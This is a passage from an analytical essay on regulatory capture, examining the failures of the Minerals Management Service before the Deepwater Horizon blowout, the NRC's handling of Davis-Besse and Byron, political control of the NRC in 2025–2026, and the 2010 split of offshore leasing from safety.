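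Investigators learned of these cases from insiders. Chris Oynes, who ran the Gulf region for MMS, reported Howard to the inspector general. A confidential source started the Lakewood investigation, and an anonymous letter started the one in Lake Charles. Prosecutors could have demanded documents at any time, but without a tip they would have had no reason to ask for an inspector's e-mails about a football game.

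### An agency that fell behind the industry

The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill, a presidential commission, investigated more broadly than the inspector general had, asking why the blowout happened and what part the government had played in it. The third chapter of its *Final Report* (2011) covers oversight of deepwater drilling in the Gulf.

The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill worked for six months and could not compel anyone to testify or hand over documents, so its chief counsel had to persuade the companies to cooperate. The commission acknowledged that its inquiry was not exhaustive, since the wreck was out of reach and engineers were still analyzing the blowout preventer. It also relied on an oil company's laboratory for the cement tests that "proved so critical" to the investigation, and thanked Chevron for running them.

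The commission mostly describes MMS as an agency that the industry outgrew. The number of producing deepwater wells in the Gulf rose from 65 in 1985 to 602 in 2009, while the agency's budget stayed roughly flat. Deepwater wells are harder to oversee than shallow ones because the pressures are higher and the equipment is more complicated, so the increase in wells probably understates how much the agency's work grew.

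After the blowout, the interior secretary set up a panel called the OCS Safety Oversight Board. The Society of Environmental Journalists reported the board's finding that offshore leasing had nearly tripled since 1982 while the regulatory staff had shrunk by a third. According to the board, the Gulf had 55 inspectors for 3,000 facilities, or about 55 facilities each, and the Pacific coast had five inspectors for 23 platforms. Gulf inspectors also told the board that operators constantly pressed them not to write up violations, on the grounds that a citation could mean a fine or an expensive stoppage.

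Inspectors were also poorly trained. Almost half of those who answered the board's survey said they had not received enough training, and MMS did not require them to pass a certification exam. Some relied on company representatives to explain the equipment they were inspecting. The agency struggled to recruit better-qualified people because oil companies paid considerably more.

The commission also blamed the agency's design, which made it responsible for both revenue and safety. Graham and Reilly told Congress that the demand for revenue and the industry's push for faster permits had together often led MMS to put revenue and permitting ahead of safety. The Interior Department split these functions in 2010 and reunited leasing with safety in 2026.

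The National Commission wrote that MMS had left many critical aspects of drilling for the industry to decide without any review (*Here's the section from the National Commission report on the MMS failure*, 2011). The agency had no detailed requirements for testing the cement that seals a well. It also had no requirement for the negative-pressure test, which the *Deepwater Horizon* crew misread. In this test, a crew lowers the pressure in a well to see whether anything leaks in.

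### Rules from the American Petroleum Institute

MMS took many of the rules it did have from the American Petroleum Institute (API), the oil industry's main trade association. API's technical committees write standards for equipment and procedures, which became binding when MMS copied them into federal regulations or referred to them there. In *How MMS's partnership with industry led to failure*, a *Washington Post* investigation, Eilperin and Higham (2010) noted that MMS finalized a rule on controlling pressure in wells two weeks after the blowout. The agency had taken the rule from API, as it had done with dozens of others.

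A regulator can borrow industry standards without being captured. The engineers on API's committees knew more about deepwater wells than anyone at MMS, and a 1995 law told federal agencies to use privately written technical standards wherever practical. If MMS had written all its rules itself, with the staff it had, they might well have been worse.

The commission concluded that API's lobbying for the industry compromised it as a source of safety standards. It also reported a complaint that API's standards had come to reflect what almost any operator could already manage instead of the industry's best practice. An agency with strong engineers could have tightened API's drafts, but MMS had few people who could tell where they were too weak. This information dependence can produce the same rules as capture even when everyone at the agency means well.

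The delay of one rule is better evidence of deliberate influence. In the early 1990s MMS began working on a requirement that every offshore operator have a safety-management system, a written plan for identifying and controlling the hazards of its operations. API published a recommended practice that companies could follow voluntarily. According to Carrigan, MMS only began preliminary work on a binding rule in 2006, and it took the spill to make the systems mandatory. The rule came out in October 2010. The commission counted almost 20 years from the first proposal to the blowout, and attributed the delays partly to industry opposition and partly to skeptical political appointees at the agency.

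The rule Interior finally issued made API's own recommended practice compulsory. The government accepted a text the industry's engineers had written, even after the worst offshore spill in American history. Companies had resisted being bound by that text for most of two decades. This example suggests that industry influence did more harm by keeping rules voluntary than by corrupting their technical content.

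### How much of this was capture?

Carrigan accepts that MMS performed badly as a regulator but doubts that capture explains much of it. He begins his chapter in Carpenter and Moss's book by observing that MMS looks like the clearest case of capture in recent history. He then disputes the two explanations he says commentators settled on, the agency's conflicting missions and its cooperative approach to the industry.

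Carrigan points out that MMS's revenue and regulatory work was already largely separate. Its revenue staff, mostly accountants and business graduates, worked in Colorado, while its engineers and inspectors worked near the Gulf. The two groups were so separate that they had trouble sharing data on oil production. Congress's auditors complained about this for years, and their complaints were mostly about revenue. From 1986 to 2009 they published 34 reports on the agency's revenue collection, seven on its offshore work and eight on both. The Regulatory Review reports Carrigan's view that, if anything, regulation interfered with revenue collection, not the reverse, and his argument that the worst misconduct took place largely in the revenue unit.

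He is right about the location of the most lurid misconduct. The sexual relationships with company representatives, the outside consulting and the 135 gifts to two employees all involved staff at Lakewood. News coverage after the spill often conflated this misconduct with the safety failures, implying that the people who took ski trips had also approved BP's well.

But Lake Charles was a safety office, and by several accounts gifts were normal practice there. Howard supervised offshore operations in New Orleans. His case and the "good friends" e-mail are more relevant to drilling safety than anything from Colorado. Neither is directly connected to Macondo, because the New Orleans district handled that well's permits and the gifts had mostly stopped three years earlier. The friendships and shared careers that Williamson described continued, and no ethics rule could have ended them.

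Carrigan's argument about separation also leaves out the conflict between leasing and safety. Revenue collection was in Colorado, but the Gulf offices handled both leasing and safety, in what he calls one tightly knit program. Even an engineer there who never met a royalty accountant would have worked every day beside colleagues whose job was to get more of the Gulf leased and drilled. If conflicting missions weakened safety regulation, the conflict more likely came from leasing than from royalties.

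His defense of the cooperative approach is stronger. From the start, the approach had support from outside the oil industry. President Clinton's program for reforming government encouraged agencies to work with those they regulated. In 1993 a group that included coastal states and environmental organizations as well as the oil industry recommended that offshore policy rest on consensus. The safety record also seemed to justify the cooperative approach. Federal offshore operations spilled about 121,000 barrels of oil in the 35 years before 2010, compared with more than 430,000 in the ten years before that. Less than three weeks before the explosion, President Obama said that "oil rigs today generally don't cause spills."

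That record misled people, however, because it came mostly from wells in shallower water and counted escaped oil but not the near misses that might have warned of a blowout. Officials with more expertise might have seen how little they could learn from it about wells under a mile of water. Congress and the White House could have learned this only from someone at the agency.

Carrigan's political explanation fits the commission's refusal to blame MMS alone, but the companies were among those pressing for more drilling. Neither Carrigan nor the commission measured how much of the political pressure began with the companies. High fuel prices and voters who wanted cheaper energy would have produced some of that pressure anyway.

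The evidence for Carpenter and Moss's three conditions is uneven. The first, that the industry acted to influence regulation, is well supported by the inspectors' accounts of pressure and by the opposition to the safety-management rule. The second is also reasonably well supported, because a binding rule arrived nearly two decades late, although politicians shared responsibility for the delay. The third, that the public lost out as a result, depends on whether an earlier rule would have made drilling safer. Advocates tend to treat that as obvious. Danielle Brian of the Project On Government Oversight, for example, called the disaster a direct result of the agency's failure to do its job (*Testimony of POGO's Danielle Brian*).

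The commission did not go that far. It called a failure of industry management the "clear root cause" of the blowout. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *BP and Other Companies Exploited a Regulatory Agency* (2017) quotes those words, then argues that the industry's exploitation of a weak regulator was also a factor. The two claims are compatible, because companies can be chiefly responsible for an accident that a competent regulator would have prevented.

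### Whether a better regulator would have prevented the blowout

The example critics cite most often is that MMS had no rule on the negative-pressure test. A rule that merely required the test would have changed nothing, because the crew ran it anyway and explained away the result. A rule that set out how to run the test and what counted as a pass might have made a difference, because the crew would have found it harder to call that result a success. Writing such a rule would have required engineers who understood how crews could misread the test, and MMS was short of them.

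The MMS's approval of BP's unusually deep cement plug is more likely to have contributed to the blowout. Graham and Reilly list the unnecessary removal of heavy mud among the main errors, and a plug at the normal depth would probably have let the crew leave more mud in place. The MMS official who handled the request might therefore have prevented the blowout, or at least made it less likely, by refusing. But the commission attributed his approval to poor training, not to gifts or friendships.

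Graham and Reilly told Congress that the United States had the highest reported rate of deaths per hour worked in offshore drilling among a group that included Britain, Norway, Canada and Australia. It also had the lowest reported rate of injuries, which suggests that American companies were failing to report many of them. The countries regulated drilling differently, and several required companies to show in advance that they could manage their risks. But they also differed in weather, labor unions, the age of their platforms and the kind of work their crews did, so regulators alone cannot explain the gap in deaths.

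Inquiries like these are good at establishing what people did and what documents contained. The inspector general could recover an e-mail from 2006 and catch an inspector changing his story, and the commission could show that a rule did not exist. But neither could observe what would have happened at Macondo under a different agency. Both also started from signs that something was wrong, and did not look for offices where inspectors had the same friendships but still wrote up violations, or for wells where an MMS engineer had refused a dangerous plan and no accident followed. Without such cases for comparison, it is impossible to say how much the inspectors' ties to the industry added to the risk.

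## The Nuclear Regulatory Commission: accused of being too lenient and too strict

If mixed duties weakened MMS, an agency responsible only for safety should have done better. Congress designed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to be such an agency. Its predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 abolished that body and gave regulation to the NRC, which opened in 1975, while promotion eventually passed to the Department of Energy. Five commissioners run the NRC. They serve fixed, staggered terms, and no more than three may belong to the same party.

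The agency still has close ties to the industry. It stations inspectors at every operating plant, and the plants pay most of its costs. According to *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, fees covered about $546 million of the NRC's $626 million budget that year, or 87%. The fees give companies limited influence, because Congress sets the budget and a plant can't withhold payment from an inspector it dislikes. But applicants for new licenses pay for reviews by the hour, so each additional question from an NRC engineer costs them money, which gives them reason to complain to Congress about slow reviews.

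### Davis-Besse

Davis-Besse is a reactor on the Ohio shore of Lake Erie, then run by FirstEnergy. Its cooling water contains boric acid, which helps control the nuclear reaction but corrodes ordinary steel. A steel lid about six inches thick closes the top of the reactor vessel, and 69 tubes called nozzles pass through the lid. Between November 2000 and April 2001, operators of four other reactors found cracks in their nozzles. In two of them, some cracks ran around the nozzle, which might eventually break off and let the cooling water escape.

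In August 2001 the NRC asked the operators of all 69 reactors of this general type about their nozzles. It wanted operators of the 12 reactors most at risk to shut down and inspect the nozzles by December 31, or explain why they could safely wait. By mid-November, Davis-Besse was the only one of the 12 where the operator had neither inspected nor agreed on a date with the agency. FirstEnergy, the operator, wanted to wait for a refueling shutdown planned for March 30, and told NRC officials what an extra shutdown would cost.

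The NRC had good reason to suspect cracks at Davis-Besse. The reactor's manufacturer had built six others that were still in operation, and all six had cracked nozzles. FirstEnergy itself estimated that between one and nine nozzles at Davis-Besse were leaking. The plant's license allowed no leaking nozzles and required a shutdown within 30 hours of finding a leak.

The NRC's inspector general, Hubert Bell, reconstructed the agency's response in *NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse Regarding Damage to the Reactor Vessel Head* (2002). On November 16 the NRC's director of reactor regulation forwarded a draft order to close the plant by the end of the year, writing that he could not be sure of protecting the public without an inspection. The agency's lawyers had no legal objection, and the order went to the commissioners on November 21.

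About six days later a senior manager telephoned FirstEnergy's president, told him about the order, and asked what the company could offer to avoid it. FirstEnergy sent a list that afternoon, offering to shut down the reactor on February 16, run it seven degrees cooler until then, and take several other precautions.

On November 28, between 12 and 16 NRC staff debated the offer for several hours. The manager in charge asked them to choose between the offer and the order, and three chose the order. The manager then asked a narrower question, whether anyone expected a nozzle to break off or any other serious event to happen before February 16, and nobody did. The director dropped the order the next day. Nobody kept minutes or an attendance list, and the NRC took a year to send FirstEnergy its reasons in writing.

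The plant shut down on February 16, 2002. Workers found five cracked nozzles, roughly what the NRC's staff had predicted. In March they also found that leaking acid had eaten a hole the size of a pineapple through the steel of the lid, which the staff had not been looking for. Only a stainless steel lining less than a third of an inch thick still held back the water, and it had started to bulge.

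Experts disagree about how close Davis-Besse came to a disaster. NRC staff calculated that a burst lining would have caused a much smaller break than the emergency cooling system was designed to handle. But the advocacy group Public Citizen points to a July 2003 inspection report in which the NRC made a preliminary finding of serious defects in that system.

Bell concluded that the delay was "driven in large part by a desire to lessen the financial impact" on FirstEnergy. NRC staff told his investigators they had considered the company's costs. The director defended this by citing one of the agency's official goals, which was to reduce unnecessary burdens on companies. Bell also found that staff wanted absolute proof of a safety problem before closing a plant, although the law let them act whenever they lacked reasonable assurance that it was safe. At Davis-Besse, they could have obtained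 that proof only by closing the plant.

The NRC's chairman, Meserve (2003), replied for all the commissioners and called four of Bell's five findings "unjustified, unfair, and misleading". He argued that the staff had considered costs only after agreeing that the plant was safe to run until February, that the August request had allowed for later dates, and that it was unfair to judge the decision by corrosion nobody at the agency knew about. He accepted only that the staff should have written down their reasons sooner and made sure they understood FirstEnergy's offer.

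Meserve is right that six more weeks would have added little to the corrosion, which had probably been going on for years. His claim that safety came before money is harder to accept. GAO hired outside nuclear engineers to check the risk estimate behind the decision, and they found it flawed and too low. Even that estimate exceeded the risk the NRC generally accepted. GAO couldn't tell whether the decision had been reasonable, because the NRC had documented so little of it.

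FirstEnergy may not have forced the NRC to give way. The company's president told Bell's investigators that he had offered to close the plant before December 31 if the agency's engineers were still unconvinced, and that a telephone call would have been enough. The director confirmed this. The NRC seems to have been more reluctant to order a shutdown than the company was to accept one. In its first 28 years the agency had ordered only one operating plant to close, in 1987, after finding control room staff asleep on duty. Such orders may be rare because the agency was timid, or because companies usually comply before an order becomes necessary.

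The failure to notice the corrosion was more serious than the delay, and had little to do with FirstEnergy's finances. According to GAO, the NRC's inspectors at the plant had seen acid deposits on the lid and air monitors clogged with them. They didn't understand what the deposits meant, and didn't fully report them to colleagues who might have. The agency also rated FirstEnergy a good performer, so it inspected the plant less. The NRC told GAO that it has to rely heavily on companies for complete and accurate information. The same dependence weakened MMS, though the NRC had far more engineers and no leases to sell.

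An outside litigator with access to the NRC's files in December 2001 would have found a detailed draft order but almost no explanation of why the agency had dropped it. The litigator would probably have missed the corrosion, because nobody at the NRC had recognized it.

### The Byron pipe

George Mulley, one of the investigators who signed the Davis-Besse report, later accused the inspector general's office of becoming too lenient. Scientific American's *Whistleblowers Say Nuclear Regulatory Commission Watchdog Is Losing Its Bite* describes his complaint, which concerned the Byron plant in Illinois. In October 2007 a worker there was cleaning rust off a 24-inch water pipe with a wire brush when the brush went through the metal. The pipe was part of a system that cools emergency equipment, and both reactors had to shut down for 12 days.

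The pipe's walls had been three-eighths of an inch thick. As the rust spread, the plant's engineers lowered the minimum thickness they would accept to three-hundredths of an inch. Mulley's team found that NRC inspectors had never checked this work. The agency had also known of a similar pipe break in Spain but had not warned its inspectors.

Mulley's report, submitted in 2009, said that the NRC had "provided little meaningful regulatory oversight" of corrosion in the system. In September 2010 the office issued a rewritten version, which put much of the blame on Exelon, the plant's owner, and left out the Spanish warning. The office also restricted the report to internal use, although such reports normally go to Congress and the public. Another former employee said that the office had become unwilling to investigate anything controversial and had dropped an inquiry into how the NRC predicts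 damage from a plane crash.

Joseph McMillan, who ran the office's investigations, said the office had completed and properly closed the plane crash inquiry. He acknowledged disagreements about Byron but stood by the report. An NRC spokesman said the agency had since told inspectors to prioritize equipment that is hard to reach or keeps deteriorating.

Mulley had an interest in defending his own draft, but his main claim doesn't rest on his word alone. A reporter obtained the official version through a freedom of information request, and its conclusions differ from those in his draft, although the facts in both are similar.

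However, the rewriting is poor evidence that the nuclear industry had captured the inspector general, because it made Exelon look worse and the NRC look better. If the office had lost its independence, it had lost it to the NRC, the agency it was supposed to watch. An outside litigator assigned permanently to one regulator could also lose independence to that regulator.

### The case that the NRC is too strict

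Many engineers, investors and politicians think the NRC's main fault is excessive caution. Officials can expect blame for an accident but rarely for a reactor that nobody built, even if a coal or gas plant runs in its place, so they have reason to keep asking for more analysis. The agency also wrote most of its rules for large reactors, and many companies now want to build small ones. The NRC's present inspector general, Robert Feitel, accepted part of this criticism in *The Inspector General's Assessment of the Most Serious Management and Performance Challenges* (2025), writing that applying the old rules to small reactors can cause delays and costs without a proportionate gain in safety.

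Congress agreed in 2024 and passed the ADVANCE Act, which required the NRC to streamline licensing and lower its hourly fees for developers of advanced reactors. President Trump went much further on May 23, 2025, with Executive Order 14300. It directed the agency to revise all its regulations within 18 months, set fixed deadlines for decisions, and cap its review fees so that slow work would cost the agency money.

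It is much less certain that the NRC is the reason the United States has built so few reactors. In *How the NRC lost its independence*, Camacho (2026) reports that Ed Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists blames cheap natural gas and a lack of financing. Judi Greenwald, who heads the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, a think tank that wants more reactors, told Camacho that the agency was already getting faster before the White House intervened. Her organization had its own complaints about the NRC. For *Improving Nuclear Regulatory Commission Organizational Culture*, it interviewed former commissioners, managers and staff and recommended changes to how the agency works.

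Critics call the NRC both too lenient and too strict, but these complaints are about different decisions, so together they don't necessarily show that the agency has the balance right. The NRC was patient with plants already running at Davis-Besse and Byron, while developers complain about how it treats reactors that haven't been built. Both complaints could be true if the agency puts the burden of proof on whoever wants a change. An engineer who wants to close a running plant would then have to prove it dangerous, and a company that wants to open a new one would have to prove it safe.

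That pattern would suit the owners of existing plants, who would avoid both shutdowns and new competitors. But ordinary caution could easily produce it, and neither the Davis-Besse report nor the account of Byron contains evidence that owners asked for slow licensing.

### White House control

In February 2025 Trump ordered independent agencies to send their significant rules to the White House for review. The NRC told Camacho that the president decides if the NRC and the White House can't agree on a rule. On June 13 Trump fired Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner, who called his removal illegal. Annie Caputo, a Republican commissioner who had long argued for lighter regulation, resigned that summer. She cited family reasons, but two people told Camacho she had hinted that she was leaving in protest or because she feared being fired.

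The NRC also dismissed its most senior staff official, the executive director for operations. Its general counsel, Brooke Poole Clark, left too. Her successor, David Taggart, was an energy industry attorney who came from the Department of Energy. In January 2026 Trump made Ho Nieh chairman. By February the agency had lost more than 10% of its staff in a year, about a third of them through buyouts.

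Three current officials told Camacho anonymously that the NRC now makes major decisions only with the consent of the White House or the Department of Energy, and sometimes on their instructions. Two Energy Department officials said its representative at the NRC had not told commissioners how to vote on any particular matter. Allison Macfarlane, who chaired the NRC under President Obama, said an agency that takes such instructions is not independent. Nieh disagrees. *‘Independence does not mean isolation’* (Acharya, 2026) reports his argument that regulators must license reactors faster because demand for power is growing rapidly.

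The dispute is sharpest over reactors that the Department of Energy or the military has already approved for its own use. David Wright, then the NRC's chairman, told senators that he had refused when an Energy Department official said at a meeting that the NRC would "sort of rubber-stamp" them. Another person familiar with the meeting said Wright had misrepresented a proposal for the agencies to do their reviews at the same time.

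The rule the agency finalized in October 2026 falls between those two accounts. The executive order, as quoted by the NRC, calls for reviews to focus solely on new risks, without revisiting those the other departments have addressed. The final rule lets companies cite the earlier approvals. But they must still show that they meet the NRC's requirements and identify any differences that could affect safety, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026). Steve Burns, another former chairman, thinks the way to judge is to watch how the agency handles the first designs that arrive this way.

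The overhaul also reduces the role of outsiders. Residents and campaign groups can challenge a reactor license at a hearing. Newsroom America reports that in October the agency set a target of finishing most of these cases in about a year and the simplest in six months. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026) notes that the version proposed in March would also have ended the agency's duty to produce a file of documents for the hearing. Under Ayres and Braithwaite's theory, outsiders who have less information are more likely to attack the wrong companies.

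In November the NRC narrowed the work of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, an independent panel of experts, to novel or safety-significant questions. Democrats in Congress had objected in July to a bill with a similar aim (Patteson, *Dems sound alarm over bill limiting independent reviews of nuclear reactors*, 2026). The committee's own chairman supported the new rule in a statement carried by Newsroom America (*NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing*, 2026).

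### Is political direction capture?

Voters elected a president who wanted more nuclear power, and Congress had already passed a law to speed up licensing. An agency that then licenses reactors faster may simply be obeying elected officials, as Carrigan argued MMS did when it leased more of the Gulf. By Carpenter and Moss's definition, anyone alleging capture would have to show that companies caused the change and that it harmed the public.

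There is some evidence about the companies, most of it second-hand. Camacho reports that prominent venture capitalists had attacked the NRC. *The Importance of an Independent Nuclear Safety Regulator* (Bowen and Ponangi, 2026) summarizes a private discussion among former commissioners and senior staff, held by Columbia University's energy policy center in February 2026. One participant claimed certain start-ups that were not working with the NRC, and their financial backers, were behind the May 2025 orders. The same person thought TerraPower, X-energy and Kairos, which were further along with their licenses, were happy with the agency. If so, part of the industry bypassed the regulator while another part was content with it. But this is one anonymous opinion, from a group with reason to resent the changes.

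The radiation rules are a better test because there are documents to examine. The NRC has long required plants to keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable", even when they are already below the legal limits, and the industry argued that this was too burdensome. In January 2026 the energy secretary dropped the standard for his own department, and a memo he signed said that one reason was to advance the department's discussions with the NRC. In July the NRC proposed removing the standard from its regulations too. The industry wanted the change, and the department that promotes nuclear power pressed for it, so Carpenter and Moss's first two conditions are at least partly met. The third depends on whether very low doses of radiation cause harm, which the NRC assumes in its existing rules and was told to reconsider in the executive order.

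Checking policy against the statutes, as Carpenter suggests, gives mixed results. The ADVANCE Act calls for faster licensing, but Hanson's removal is harder to reconcile with the 1974 act. A participant in the Columbia discussion pointed out that the 1974 act lists inefficiency, neglect of duty and malfeasance as grounds for removing a commissioner, and said that the White House had fired Hanson without cause.

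There is strong evidence that the NRC has lost independence from the president, and weaker evidence that the industry has captured it. But losing independence from the president makes capture by the industry easier. A company that wanted a rule changed used to have to persuade three of the five commissioners, who explained their votes in writing. Now it may have to persuade only the White House, which negotiates with the agency in private. The industry could come to regret this, since a later president who opposed nuclear power would have the same control.

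White House review hasn't always helped developers. NRC commissioners were ready to publish a draft rule on fusion reactors in May 2025, but it was still at the White House in February 2026.

### Fewer experts

Legal independence is of limited use to an agency that can't check what it is told. An NRC with fewer experienced engineers will have to rely more on applicants' analyses and on the Department of Energy's earlier reviews, whoever appoints its commissioners. Participants in the Columbia discussion worried about experienced people leaving early. They also thought that staff who had seen a commissioner lose his job would doubt that managers would support an unpopular finding. At Davis-Besse, three people had been willing to vote for the shutdown order in front of their managers.

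The NRC's Office of the Inspector General recently found weaknesses in the agency's review of a change that appeared to let some plants test certain valves every six years instead of every two. These valves keep high-pressure reactor water out of pipes too weak to hold it. The office found that the NRC had approved the change without adequately explaining its technical reasons or questioning the lack of risk information in the application. It found no immediate danger and rejected a claim that the agency had abandoned its risk goals. The case resembles Davis-Besse in its poor documentation, but the inspector general did not link it to staff losses or pressure from the White House.

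Feitel also did not list staff losses or political direction among the agency's five most serious challenges in December 2025, although the first on his list was reforming regulation while preserving its integrity. He may have thought them less pressing, but he also works for a president who had fired one of the agency's commissioners. Congress's auditors were more direct about staffing. GAO's *Nuclear Power*, published in September 2026, called on the NRC, which expects a big increase in applications, to improve how it assesses its workforce needs.

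Those employees also have many rules to rewrite. A letter to Nieh published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) counted 47 regulations and 71 guidance documents under revision, and questioned whether anyone had adequately evaluated their combined effect on safety. *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) reports that one of the proposals, on reactor licensing, ran to 553 pages.

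### What one agency's record can prove

The Davis-Besse case alone shows that a regulator with no duty to promote its industry can still let a company's finances influence its safety decisions. It doesn't show how often this happens, because investigators looked closely at Davis-Besse only after workers had found the hole.

Lyman calls the current overhaul an experiment to test whether regulation has been holding nuclear power back. As an experiment, it is badly controlled, because more reactors might be built even if the rules had stayed the same. Congress has just given advanced reactor projects $3 billion, and technology companies want electricity for AI.

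The effect on safety will be even harder to see. The NRC aims to keep the risk of core damage at each reactor to no more than one event in 10,000 years of operation. If 100 reactors exactly met that goal, the chance of a decade with no core damage would be about 90%. If the new rules doubled the risk, it would still be about 82%.

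## Reorganizations: what happens when safety is separated from promotion

When a government changes an agency's duties, comparing the agency's record before and after can help show how those duties affected its behavior. The United States has made such a change twice in offshore drilling. In 2011 it took safety away from the officials who lease tracts to oil companies, and in July 2026 it recombined the two jobs. If leasing had made MMS lenient, the safety agency that succeeded it should have been stricter, because it had no leases to sell.

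### The 2010 breakup

On May 19, 2010, while oil was still pouring from the Macondo well, Interior Secretary Ken Salazar signed an order dividing MMS into three. The Bureau of Ocean Energy Management (BOEM) would handle leasing, the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE) would regulate safety, and an Office of Natural Resources Revenue would collect the revenue, about $13 billion a year. Salazar said MMS had "three distinct and conflicting missions" (Department of the Interior, *Salazar Divides MMS's Three Conflicting Missions*, 2010).

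Hardly anyone in Congress had wanted to break up MMS before the spill. As Carrigan recounts, Interior had created the agency in 1982 to bring together offshore work that two older agencies had shared. A House committee had complained that the division led to "neglect, duplication, and turf wars". In the years before the blowout, members of Congress introduced several bills to reorganize MMS, mostly to improve royalty collection, but none would have broken it up.

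The revenue staff in Colorado already worked apart from everyone else, so their new office opened within five months. Separating leasing from safety was harder, and BOEM and BSEE did not open until October 1, 2011. Both still reported to the same assistant secretary.

### What the commission wanted

The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill called Salazar's plan a significant improvement, but thought it left safety officials too exposed to pressure to increase production and revenue. It proposed an independent safety agency within the Interior Department. Boesch (2011), one of the commissioners, explained the design to Congress in *Discussion Draft Legislation to Reorganize the Interior Department's Offshore Energy Agencies*. Some had urged the commission to move safety to a different department, but the commission decided that the agency could stay in Interior if its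 director reported directly to the secretary.

The president would appoint the director, with the Senate's approval, for five or six years, so the director could stay in office after that president had left. Fees from the offshore industry would pay for the agency, much as telecommunications companies pay for the Federal Communications Commission. In 2011 inspection fees covered only about 3% of the offshore regulator's budget, and Boesch estimated that a few cents per barrel of oil would cover the essential work. The commission also wanted salaries high enough to attract engineers who could earn more at an oil company.

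Interior adopted the separation, but not the fixed term or the direct reporting line to the secretary. A House bill drafted in 2011 would have written the three-way division into law, though it too kept the safety agency under an assistant secretary. Congress did not pass it, so the separation depended on a secretary's order that a later secretary could replace.

### The safety bureau at work

Carrigan considers the breakup largely symbolic. He cites a 2012 GAO review that found BOEM and BSEE shared a computer system and were still in the New Orleans office they had occupied as parts of MMS. Officials planning the split had identified 49 ways the two bureaus depended on each other. A senior official told GAO that staff could still "walk down the hall" to settle a question.

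Much of this contact was useful. Studies of where the oil lay, for example, helped both the officials who leased tracts and those who regulated what companies did there. Despite this contact, BSEE had its own director and budget, so its inspectors no longer worked for a manager who also sold leases. Carrigan's evidence shows that the two staffs kept talking, but it doesn't show whether leasing officials could still get their way when they disagreed with safety officials.

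Later reviews found that BSEE was slow to become a competent regulator. GAO's *Oil and Gas Management* (2016) found that the bureau still investigated accidents under pre-blowout procedures that did not cover how to plan an inquiry or document evidence. It also had no criteria for choosing between a warning and a fine, so companies could not predict how it would treat a violation.

GAO also found that BSEE had undone one of its own reforms. In 2011, BSEE had made its regional environmental staff report to a division chief at headquarters, because investigators thought MMS had let oil and gas development take priority over the environment. In February 2015, BSEE put them back under their regional directors and gave no reason in its planning documents. A similar but broader concern had led to the breakup of MMS, yet BSEE seems to have reversed the reform without analyzing the risks.

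Inspections improved slowly too. BSEE had to inspect every offshore facility each year, regardless of risk. In 2012 it began developing a way to identify the riskiest production platforms for closer attention, but it halted a 2016 trial, partly because its model for ranking the platforms was not useful enough. GAO's *Oil and Gas Management* (2017) blamed managers at headquarters, who had not made proper use of advice from regional staff with long experience of such inspections. BSEE had also tried three times to develop measures of its own performance but used none of them.

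In February 2017 GAO added the restructuring of offshore oversight to its High-Risk List, which names the federal programs it considers most in need of reform. The Energy Workforce & Technology Council's *Offshore Oil and Gas Oversight Removed from GAO High Risk List* reports that GAO later removed it, after BSEE carried out a program of more than 180 actions. The council is a trade group, but GAO's records show that by late 2021 the bureau had new investigation procedures and had acted on the recommendations in both reports.

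Some weaknesses remained. The Transportation Research Board's *Modernizing the U.S. Offshore Oil and Gas Inspection Program for Increased Agility* (2021) still urged BSEE to concentrate on the riskiest operators instead of trying to inspect every platform. GAO's *Offshore Oil and Gas* (2024) found that the bureau's citations and orders did little to make companies meet deadlines for dismantling old wells and platforms. GAO (2025) listed better oversight of offshore oil and gas among its most important unfinished recommendations for Interior.

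Most of these failures look like poor management. In 2017 GAO attributed them largely to weak leadership and coordination, not to pressure for more drilling. Separation may have removed a conflict of interest, but it did not supply the procedures or skills MMS had lacked. BSEE took about a decade to build some of them.

### Why the years after 2010 prove little

Axios' *Ex-offshore drilling regulator "baffled" by Interior plans* (2017) reported that Michael Bromwich, who led the breakup, believed the post-spill overhaul was one of the factors that had made offshore drilling safer. He may be right, but he was judging his own work, and so much else changed at the same time that the overhaul's effect is hard to isolate.

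Interior tightened its safety rules before BSEE opened. In October 2010 it required more testing of blowout preventers and independent checks on well designs. It also required companies to have safety-management systems in place by November 2011, about six weeks after BSEE opened. A fall in accidents from 2012 onward could have come from the new rules, the new bureau or both.

Congress also approved $29 million in emergency funds, and the Obama administration then asked for budget authority 36% above its original request. Drilling declined for a while because Interior suspended deepwater work and did not approve another deepwater well until the end of February 2011. Four of the largest oil companies set up a joint venture to build equipment for containing a blowout.

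The press and Congress also paid more attention after the spill. Carrigan counted articles in the *New York Times* and *Washington Post* that mentioned offshore oil or gas, and found 20 in March 2010 and more than 200 in May. MMS officials or their successors testified at 13 hearings on regulation in 2010, compared with one in the previous 14 years. By 2012 the number had fallen to three. A company that expects reporters and senators to examine its next accident will probably be more careful, regardless of which agency inspects it.

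A reorganization that follows a disaster also tends to look successful because disasters are rare, so the years after one will usually be better than the year in which it happened, even if nobody does anything. MMS lasted 28 years and had one blowout on the scale of Macondo. If that reflects the true risk, and separating the bureaus did nothing to reduce it, the chance of getting through the nearly 15 years since without another was about 59%. If separation had cut the risk in half, the chance would have been about 77%, so we would expect no second Macondo in either case.

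Smaller accidents and near misses happen often enough to give a better measure, but the United States had collected poor data on them. The commission said that companies had no legal duty to report near misses or uncontrolled releases of oil and gas. MMS had tried to require more reporting but failed after the White House budget office accepted industry complaints about the cost. According to the National Academy of Engineering and National Research Council's *Regulatory Reform* (2012), MMS had last analyzed offshore incidents for the year 2000. Better reporting after 2010 would have raised the number of recorded incidents even if drilling was becoming safer.

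### Britain, Norway and Japan

Other countries had separated the two jobs earlier. In July 1988 an explosion and fire destroyed Piper Alpha, a production platform off Scotland, and killed 167 people. Britain's energy department was responsible for both developing North Sea oil and regulating its safety. After a public inquiry, the government moved offshore safety to the Health and Safety Executive, which regulated all kinds of workplaces and had no stake in how much oil the country produced.

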